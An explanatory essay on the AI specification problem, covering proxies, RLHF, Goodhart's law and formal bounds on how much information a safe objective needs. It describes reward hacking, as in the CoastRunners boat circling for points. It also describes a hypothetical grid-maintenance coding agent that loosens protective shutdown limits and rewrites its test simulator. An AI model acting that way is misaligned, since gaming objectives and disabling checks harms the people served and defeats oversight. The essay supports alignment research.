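# Can human preferences be specified for a superintelligent system without relying on a flawed proxy?

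## The problem: a specification short enough to write is only a proxy

Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence system has to specify what it should aim for. This *specification* may be a line of code that counts points, a body of human judgements, a written document, or a procedure for working out the aim later. The specification problem is the difficulty of making the specification match what people want. The problem is most serious for plans to build *superintelligence*, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines as systems more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Soares (2015) observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that such a system is attractive because it could find plans its programmers never imagined. For the same reason, they could not check its options beforehand and rule out the bad ones.

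The standard small example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the score, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

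The learning had worked correctly, since circling earned a higher score than racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward given along the way that is meant to make a task easier to learn, and points out that it changed which behaviour was best.

### True utility, proxy and optimisation pressure

Researchers describe this gap with two functions. *True utility* represents what people want by giving every state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Nobody has this function, but researchers assume it exists so they can consider how far another objective falls short of it. A *proxy* is the simpler objective that a system is given or learns instead.

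In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth studies when maximising a proxy does harm. He uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that affects how good things are. True utility depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, typically those that someone can measure. The boat's score is a proxy of this kind because it counts targets hit but leaves out progress round the course, collisions and fire. Other proxies might cover the right features with the wrong weights, or track something that has only correlated with the thing of interest so far, as citation counts have with good research.

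True utility may not exist. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, and that people across cultures interpret widely valued concepts such as truthfulness differently. However, one of the conditions under which Neth derives harm from proxies requires only some ordering of states from better to worse, possibly with gaps, and no exact numbers. If people's wants do not yield even a partial ordering, the designer is arguably worse off, because the specification has nothing definite to match.

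*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system's choices concentrate on options that score high on its objective. An agent that picks at random exerts none. One that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of its options exerts some, and one that always takes the highest-scoring option exerts the most. Maier and colleagues formalise this for training by considering the models in the top fraction α by proxy score and letting α shrink towards zero.

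### Learning the objective from people

OpenAI considered human feedback as one remedy for the boat, and a very small amount might have kept the agent from going in circles. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. RLHF has three steps.

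The first is to collect comparisons. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Asking for a numerical rating of every answer would be simpler, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Choosing between two answers reduces the inconsistency, and having a machine do most of the judging reduces the cost.

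That machine is the *reward model*, and fitting it is the second step. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the human choices according to the rule

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of two points raises the chance to about 88 percent.

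In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the *base policy*, a reference copy from before this step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a model trained to maximise the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. (Writers divide the process differently. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts an initial round of supervised fine-tuning as the first step.)

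With RLHF, the designer doesn't have to write an objective by hand, but the learned objective is still a proxy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces the reward model as a stand-in for a true reward that nobody can access. The reward model predicts which of two answers a person picked, and that choice depends on what the person noticed and knew at the time.

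### Neth's dilemma

Decision theory advises an agent to maximise a utility function, and Neth asks which function to use. A *broad* utility function is sensitive to many features of the world, which makes it a plausible measure of value but also means that people typically cannot write it down and use it. A *narrow* utility function is sensitive to only a few features, such as money. People can write it down, but if the omitted features matter enough, maximising it eventually lowers true utility.

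Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms (for example, if it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c) behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. One could therefore ask only that an AI system obey the axioms, without choosing a function for it, but Neth finds this guidance extremely thin because a system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences as well brings the difficulty back, since under suitable assumptions that is the same task as learning the matching utility function.

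Neth derives harm only in the long run and leaves open how soon it arrives, which limits any argument built on the dilemma. A proxy can improve matters for a while, which is why people use proxies. He still expects AI to be a bad case, because developers train these systems under heavy optimisation pressure and may deploy them on a planetary scale.

### The argument in numbered premises

Applied to superintelligence, the worry takes the following form.

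1. What people want is too extensive and too intricate to state completely by practical means.
2. Any practical specification is therefore a proxy.
3. A capable system maximises the proxy it is given.
4. Maximising a fixed proxy over outcomes eventually does serious harm by true utility.

Conclusion: no practical specification is safe to hand to a superintelligent maximiser.

"Practical" here means *tractable*: people could produce the specification, and check it, with the time, data and computation they have.

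The case for premise 1 begins with failed attempts. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Hibbard later acknowledged to be flawed, to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and then build a machine that maximises what the recogniser detects. The easiest way to get a high count is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic figures that imitate happiness. If the designer requires the emotions to come from real humans, the machine can score well by drugging people, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate their brains directly. Each patch blocks one route, but the machine still maximises the count. Soares draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have many independent parts and that an error in one of them could destroy nearly all the value, but he assumes the thesis and does not defend it. Marklund and colleagues make a related claim by giving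 a lower bound on the number of bits a safe objective must contain.

Value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence, is an attempt to deny premise 1. Soares compares it to recognising cats in videos, which a trained system can do even though nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video shows a cat. Data might similarly convey preferences that nobody could write down. On its own, the failure of hand-written objectives is therefore weak support for premise 1, because the premise also has to cover data sets and procedures.

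Some proposals reject the step to premise 2. A specification might *refer* to what people want without listing it, as "the contents of this library" refers to every book in a building without naming one. If a system could follow such a reference correctly, an incomplete description would not have to be a proxy.

Methods that limit optimisation target premise 3. A system that stays close to a base policy, or that stops training early, still has a proxy but does not fully maximise it. The premise can also be disputed as a description of present technology. Neth acknowledges that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial, and Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a system and then deploy it with frozen parameters, after which it is not explicitly optimising anything. Some researchers worry that such a system may still behave as if it were optimising.

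Premise 4 contains several qualifications, and different proposals rely on different ones. If the system remains uncertain about its objective and people correct it over time, the proxy is not *fixed*. If the objective scores actions directly, for instance by their resemblance to what a human would do, the system is not maximising over *outcomes*. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score only outcomes consequentialist, and they see a drawback in abandoning them. A designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how, whereas a system that imitates human actions can do only what humans can already do. Giving the system narrow tasks limits what it can affect, which makes *serious* harm less likely. Keeping it corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction or shutdown, relies on the word *eventually*, since people could then halt it before the harm arrives.

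One can also accept all four premises and still decline to build the maximiser. Maier and colleagues come close to this position when they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

### A correct specification and an adopted one

Premise 3 assumes that a system pursues the objective its designers trained it on, but training can fail to instil that objective. This failure is called *inner misalignment*, while a flaw in the specification itself is called *outer misalignment*. The CoastRunners boat is a clear case of outer misalignment, because the agent effectively pursued the score it had been given.

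Maier and colleagues list three errors that break what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the common belief that training yields a model that satisfies its stated objective. The model may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the situations the model will meet (estimation error), and the training algorithm does not reach the best solution available to it (optimisation error). The assumption holds only if all three errors are exactly zero, which never happens in practice. This is a strict standard, though, and a tiny error might be harmless. Estimation error is the most troubling because it changes the objective that the model in effect learns. For example, an insect classifier may learn to look for foliage if the insects in its training pictures always sit on leaves.

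Greater intelligence does not close this gap by itself, because knowing what someone meant gives no motive to do it. Soares compares a machine that understands its makers' intentions to humans, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

If the system is inner misaligned, premise 3 is false as written, because the system pursues something other than the proxy it was given. This offers little reassurance, since nobody would have chosen the objective it pursues, and a perfect specification would not have prevented the problem.

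### What would count as success

The strictest standard is a *perfect match*, in which the proxy ranks every outcome as true utility does. A maximiser needs only that any outcome that is best by the proxy is also best by true utility. Maier and colleagues regard some mismatch between the objective and the developer's intent as inevitable, and if a perfect match were required, premises 1 and 2 would nearly settle the question.

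A looser standard is *bounded loss*, which Neth measures in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the status quo minus that of the same proxy-maximising state. In his example, true utility is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty, and the resources to spend on them are limited. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in all. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, an ideal loss of roughly 2.4. If the world started with 3 of each, the actual loss is about 1.75. If it started with 2 of each, maximising the proxy leaves the world slightly better off than before, though the ideal loss is the same. On this standard a proxy can even be the sensible choice, because finding and maximising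 true utility has drawbacks that may outweigh the ideal loss.

The third standard is *avoiding catastrophe*. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of the starting point before anyone deploys the AI, and the lower one is close to the value that results when a very capable system optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps running as humans now run it, which is the upper baseline. If the agent is rewarded for a low count of outages, it might loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and so risk a catastrophic blackout. A system can meet this standard and still achieve only a small part of the good it could do.

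The conclusion of the numbered argument is about safety, so its defenders have to show that premise 4 holds for catastrophic harm. Examples like the boat do not show this. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that most published cases of systems exploiting their objectives are benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective once they see the fault.

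## How much information a safe specification would need

Failed objectives are weak evidence for premise 1, the claim that people cannot practically state everything they want. A stronger argument would establish a minimum length for any specification that works.

### Wishes and missing values

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a non-sentient device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A wheelchair user whose mother is trapped in a burning building shows the device her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a regret button and makes futures in which the user presses it extremely unlikely, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it.

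If the user forbids explosions, the mother may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new prohibition records a judgement about one more path through time, so the wish grows into a giant lookup table. Yudkowsky grants that something shorter could replace the table, since a brain has finite complexity and a finite message could therefore describe every judgement its owner would make. (The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.) But he concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

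The story shows only that a criterion can fail without any intelligence or malice behind it, and that people leave out prohibitions because the bad plans would never occur to them. It does not show how long a working criterion has to be. A rescue also does not require a complete ranking of outcomes, since the user could describe a single good one, such as a firefighter leading the mother out by a route clear of the flames. But that particular rescue may be impossible, and the Outcome Pump breaks down if its user asks for something too improbable. The user would therefore need a list of acceptable rescues, without knowing beforehand which of them the circumstances allow. The mathematics below depends heavily on the length of that list.

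In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story, objecting to readers who took it as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand human values. He writes that the story is about the complexity of what a designer has to get a system to want.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky separately argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a system with every human value except boredom (the dislike of repetition) might find the best possible experience and then fill the universe with copies of it. He thinks omitting a single value would be ruinous in more than one case, but not in every case.

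Complexity measures how long a full description of values would be, and fragility measures how much is lost when part of that description is missing. If values were complex but robust, a short approximation would be good enough. The boredom example makes it plausible that some omissions would be disastrous, but it doesn't show how many. A set of values with five essential parts would be fragile but still easy to write down.

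A short specification might also exist that nobody can find. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, agrees that human values are too complex to program directly, and remarks that if people could state them exactly and briefly, there would be much less moral disagreement. He proposes building the complex aim out of many simple ones, each needing relatively few lines of code. To aim at happiness, a designer might reward smiles, laughter, spoken reports of happiness, contented sighs, certain brain scans and a lack of coercion, and constrain how the system may trade them off. He hopes the system will look for the one thing that underlies them all. Petersen concedes that nobody knows the right ingredients or proportions, and that after a first failure with a superintelligence, people would probably not get another attempt. Premise 1 could be true even if the shortest safe specification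 fitted on a page, because people would still have to find and check it.

### Incomplete contracts and unmeasured work

Economists know a version of this problem from contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it leaves out situations or qualities that matter to the parties, as nearly all real contracts do. Marklund and colleagues compare designing a reward function to the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can observe only imperfectly. They cite a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, for this comparison. Contracts between people often work despite their gaps, partly because courts, reputation and custom cover what the text omits. A designer cannot assume that anything similar will constrain an AI system.

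A 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom shows that agents with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. In its model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its output, but the evaluation covers only K of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1, the *alignment gap*, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to aims it has taken on as its own. If a quality deserves weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent gives it weight λr + (1 − λ)w. For an unmeasured quality, r is 0, so the agent gives it only (1 − λ)w. Unmeasured qualities therefore lose the most weight relative to their true importance, and the agent puts less effort into them than the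 designer would choose.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that tone and accuracy matter equally, that the evaluation rewards tone at its true weight and ignores accuracy, and that each quality grows as the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is even. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent on tone and 20 percent on accuracy, and total value falls by about 5 percent. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23 percent. The loss never exceeds 30 percent in this example because a neglected quality can fall no lower than zero, so the model predicts distortion but cannot represent active harm.

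It also doesn't establish premise 1, because one of its axioms is that the evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter (K < N). Wang and Huang think no alignment researcher should deny this axiom, though they allow that formal verification might be an exception.

Wang and Huang derive a reason to expect coverage to get worse as systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality that matters (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did the output of one make sense as input to the other?). If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. If the developer can evaluate five qualities per tool, coverage drops from about 91 percent with 10 tools to about 10 percent with 100. One overall score for the whole job would cause no distortion if it equaled true utility, which is itself a single number. Wang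 and Huang object that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback, but what matters is whether every important quality affects the score in the right proportion. Counting dimensions does not settle how much information that takes.

### A lower bound in bits

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who encodes what people want in a message of k bits. The agent builds its proxy from that message alone, then learns how its environment works and carries out whichever policy maximises the expected proxy. True utility depends only on the outcome and lies between −1 and 1. Four quantities determine how long the message must be, and the first three make their definition of catastrophe exact.

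*Contemporary value* is the best expected true utility that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or about what people want. An example of such a policy is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot. The robot would fall over, and the world would carry on much as before.

*Primordial value* is the best expected true utility that results from fully optimising an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network would rearrange the world to increase that output, and people would probably find the result worthless. In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it. An agent that maximised the opposite of true utility could produce a worse outcome, but their definition of catastrophe does not require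 one that extreme.

The *safety threshold* can be anywhere from contemporary value down to primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true utility that blind optimisation produces.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring about that outcome. The outcome's *expected attainability* is the average of this probability over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome.

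Theorem 1 then states that if the maximiser's expected true utility reaches the threshold V†, the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) ).

r\* is true utility, r̂ is the proxy, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits the proxy carries about true utility. V̄ is primordial value, and σ̄ is the associated standard deviation. Bern(q) is the distribution of a coin that gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The message cannot be shorter than the mutual information. If its length can vary with its content, the lower bound on its average length falls slightly, by only about 23 bits at 4 million bits.

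Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case. In an infinite list of outcomes, each has the same small chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. One group is drawn, and only its outcomes are attainable. The agent sees which group was drawn and brings about the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

However, the designer had to choose the proxy before the draw, so it has to work for every group. If the proxy contains no information, the top-scoring outcome in any group is safe only at the base rate, which here is the primordial value. Raising its chance of being safe to the threshold takes at least the number of bits in the KL term. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer needs at least that many bits for each of the 1/p groups. Concentrating on a few groups would not reduce the total,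 because the KL term is convex, so for a given average level of safety the total is lowest when every group is equally safe.

Random behaviour remains fairly safe in the toy case because Marklund and colleagues assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. A clumsy agent mostly leaves things as they are, whereas an agent that can reach any attainable outcome depends on the proxy to choose a good one.

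### How large the bound is

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second parameter, V̄ + σ̄/2, is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. The second parameter would have this value if blind optimisation produced an outcome of true utility 1 about four times in a million and of true utility 0 otherwise. With these values, the bound depends on p as follows.

| Highest expected attainability (p) | Minimum information | Equivalent file size |
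|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | 500 megabytes |
| 1 in 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 bits | 500 terabytes |

The smallest of these files is about as long as a paragraph of text, and half a megabyte is roughly the length of a novel. If the designer communicates by choosing between pairs of answers, and nobody selects the pairs with human wants in mind, each choice conveys at most one bit. The half-megabyte file would then take at least 4 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. The 500-terabyte file would take about half a million comparisons from every person alive.

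The other parameters matter much less. Lowering the second parameter from 0.001 to one in a million raises the KL term from 4 bits to about 9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 raises it to about 10. (The higher threshold is arguably more natural, because if every outcome has true utility 0 or 1, an agent that just meets a threshold of 0.5 produces a worthless outcome half the time.) Whether premise 1 follows from the theorem therefore depends mainly on how small attainability is.

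Marklund and colleagues roughly estimate how much information a safe specification would need for the coding agent on the electricity grid. An outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and describing one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of records, and that many terabytes would be prohibitive.

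This estimate needs more support than the paper gives it. Identifying a safe record takes far fewer bits than writing one out in full. By the paper's analysis, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, it takes about 10 bits, however long each record is. For the KL term to reach a terabyte, the second parameter would have to be smaller than one in two to the power of several trillion. That may be true of raw records, since a random string of characters almost never resembles the log of a working grid. But no grid could produce most of those strings, and ruling them out takes knowledge of how grids work, not of what people want. The figure of millions or billions of contingencies is also a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement.

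### The assumptions behind the theorem

Theorem 1 assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Learning that a blackout in one town is bad would then reveal nothing about a blackout in the next town. Real learners depend on generalising between similar outcomes in this way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the independence assumption a little. It divides the outcomes into cells known to the agent. All outcomes in a cell have the same true utility, but different cells remain independent, so the agent generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all beyond it. The bound keeps its form, except that p becomes the highest expected attainability of any cell, where attainability is the chance of bringing about some outcome in the cell. That chance can be much higher than the chance of bringing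 about a particular outcome, and a higher p makes the bound smaller.

Marklund and colleagues argue that it need not shrink at all. If each policy leads to one definite outcome, and outcomes in the same cell are always attainable together or not at all, then a cell is exactly as hard to reach as any one of its members. They call the second assumption an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but their argument depends on the extreme form. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. If no cell is easier to reach than this one, the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Reality presumably lies between these cases. A broad category such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" can be reached in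 many ways, and obstacles to one need not block the others.

When the bound is low, this theorem no longer shows that a safe specification is hard to write, but writing one could still be hard. The difficulty then depends largely on whether the outcomes people care about fall into a manageable number of broad categories, or whether small differences within a category can still be disastrous, as *Value is Fragile* suggests.

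Both theorems also assume that true utility is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Careless policies can still lead mostly to the better attainable outcomes, which is how random behaviour can be safe. In the real world, however, what is attainable partly reflects what people want, because they use locks, circuit breakers and laws to make some harmful outcomes harder to reach. Where such barriers hold, the message can be shorter. It is uncertain how well they would hold against a superintelligence. In the grid example, the coding agent loosens the protective limits and rewrites the simulator that is supposed to test its code.

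Finally, in the model, the designer must fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The factor 1/p comes from this requirement, because a designer who cannot wait for the draw has to plan for every group. In the toy case, an agent that first found out which outcomes were attainable and then asked about those would need information about only one group, so the minimum would drop from 4 million bits to about 4. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective over time, and expect this to reduce what the designer must specify in advance. This reduction depends on people being able to judge the outcomes that the agent describes to them, and on the agent waiting for their answer.

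The theorem therefore supports premise 1 for a fixed consequentialist objective that a system maximises without restraint. (Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can do some good if the optimisation is weak enough.)

### Whether pretraining text is part of the message

Marklund and colleagues present their results as applying to any objective that modern industrial development pipelines produce. In those pipelines, a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a large amount of human writing. People wrote the complaints, laws, novels and advice columns in that text for their own purposes, but they contain a lot of evidence about what people want. The proof requires the proxy to depend on true utility only through the message, so if this text influences the proxy, it has to count as part of the message.

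The theorem then limits the total information that reaches the system, not its designers' effort. A 50-terabyte corpus, for example, would be a hundred million times larger than the half-megabyte minimum in the illustration, but only a tenth of the 500-terabyte one. It would contribute less information than its raw size suggests, because much of the text is repetitive or has little to do with anyone's preferences. Counting the text as part of the message also makes another condition of the theorem harder to meet, that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what true utility reveals. Human writing describes both the world and what people want, so a proxy built from it could omit contingency plans for environments that the text rules out.

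The alternative is to treat the text as background that the agent has before the message arrives, so that only the designers' own contribution counts. But an agent with that background can already guess that a blackout in the next town is also bad, so the utilities of different outcomes are no longer independent and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The designers may then need to supply relatively few bits, enough to direct the system to what it already knows about what people want. Neither theorem gives the number of bits this would take, and a system that knows what people want may still not adopt it as its aim.

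## When maximising a proxy does harm

Premise 4 is that maximising a fixed proxy over outcomes eventually does serious harm. People often defend it by citing Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version covers how the measure fails or whether anyone ends up worse off than before.

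### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that is further above average in height than in skill.

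*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy reaches extreme values in conditions where its usual relationship to what it stands for no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low above the speeds they were designed for, so the relationship between their readings and damage changes in the worst storms.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers are both longer and better. In that case, training a language model to write longer answers produces longer answers of the same quality, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.

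*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that these mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and an independent error, and both have the same bell-shaped spread. Someone who scores 4 points above average then has an expected ability only 2 points above average, but the top scorers are still the best people to choose, so this kind of error causes disappointment rather than harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful, and proves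 that which one holds depends on how often very large errors occur. Premise 4 needs the strong law, and whether that law applies depends on what the proxy gets wrong.

### Proxies that omit something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, introduced the model that Neth uses, in which the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. A cost function that increases with every feature determines which states the available resources allow, and each feature has a lower bound. The system changes the world step by step within these limits until the proxy is as high as possible.

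Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that an omitted feature were above its lower bound. The system could lower it without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

This proof assumes that every omitted feature uses resources that could otherwise raise the proxy. A feature that needs no such resources would be safe, but the more uses a system can find for land, energy or people's attention, the fewer such features there are.

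Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features cannot add up to more than 100. Designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they include only those two in the proxy. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the measured pair, true utility first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four features equal 5. The proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being fall to zero. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

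Driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad, so a second theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. The condition, *compactness*, is that for every level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources allow is closed and bounded, even when the features' lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unaffordable or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to secure this, because trade-offs that are worthwhile at first become counterproductive later. If compactness holds, optimising any proxy that omits a feature eventually brings true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough.

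Much depends on that proviso, as Neth shows with his example, where true utility is happiness plus beauty (x + y) and the proxy is happiness alone. The feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither good below zero. When y is zero, 2^x can be at most 19, so x can be at most about 4.25. One route from a start at (3, 3) looks like this:

| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
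| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best feasible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Further along | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last quarter of a unit of happiness costs two units of beauty.

Compactness holds in this example wherever the world starts, so it cannot explain why the proxy harms someone who starts at (3, 3) but not someone who starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. Neth therefore considers the condition too weak. The lower bound on beauty protects the person who starts at (2, 2). If beauty could fall to −10, the system would push it there for less than a tenth of a unit of extra happiness, and true utility would drop to about −5.7. So it matters whether the proxy leaves out something that can only get so bad, such as the loss of a forest, which people can cut down only once, or something like suffering, which has no obvious maximum.

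Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes every true utility function with a floor. If utility never falls below some value, then every state the resource constraint allows meets any level chosen below that value, and the set of those states is unbounded if one ignores the limits on individual features. Yet proxies can fail in such worlds too. Passing x + y through the logistic function keeps true utility between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Maximising the proxy leads to the same corner as before, but compactness no longer holds. Bounded utilities are also hard to dismiss as a special case, because Marklund and colleagues use one in their theorem about bits, and Neth notes that unbounded ones cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

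He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy misses the best feasible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum in the status quo, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. In the example, both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

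Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it explains, since the first theorem adds only that the optimiser will reach the minimum. That makes its plausibility important. Neth supports it with the thought that the world is already somewhat well rounded, and that people should not change it radically if they cannot measure everything that matters. This is persuasive when resources are fixed. A superintelligence would probably expand them. If the limit of 20 in the example rose above 65, the system could produce more than 6 units of happiness alone, and even the person who started at (3, 3) would end up better off in a world without beauty. (They would still miss out on a great deal, since the best state under a limit of 65 has a true utility of about 10.)

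The result changes if the two goods multiply instead of adding up, because then no amount of happiness makes up for a complete lack of beauty. When a proxy omits a feature, premise 4 therefore depends largely on whether abundance in some respects can compensate for total loss in another. Yudkowsky uses the example of a future without boredom to argue that it sometimes cannot.

Both theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under strong assumptions, people can avoid the loss by repeatedly replacing the proxy.

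### Proxies that weigh the right things wrongly

A designer might include everything that matters and still get the relative importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using a general definition of an optimiser. The optimiser starts from some probability distribution over states of the world. As its power grows, it moves probability towards states that score high on its objective, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies close to the highest score. A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, in this limit, expected true utility is η or lower for every starting distribution and every such optimiser. It is simply *catastrophic* if expected true utility falls to the lowest value in the model. This is a more extreme definition than the threshold Marklund and colleagues use.

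A *tradeoff proxy* rises with the same features as true utility, but it can trade them off at different rates. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible states where no feature can increase without another decreasing. By Theorem 6.1, when the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or lower. Maximising the proxy always leads to the frontier because the proxy rises with every feature. For any state on the frontier, however bad, Cross and colleagues can construct an increasing function that has its maximum there.

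One example is an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and it values both. Buying better ingredients means serving fewer but better meals. At one end of this tradeoff, the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A proxy that rewards both meals and satisfaction can still have its maximum at that point.

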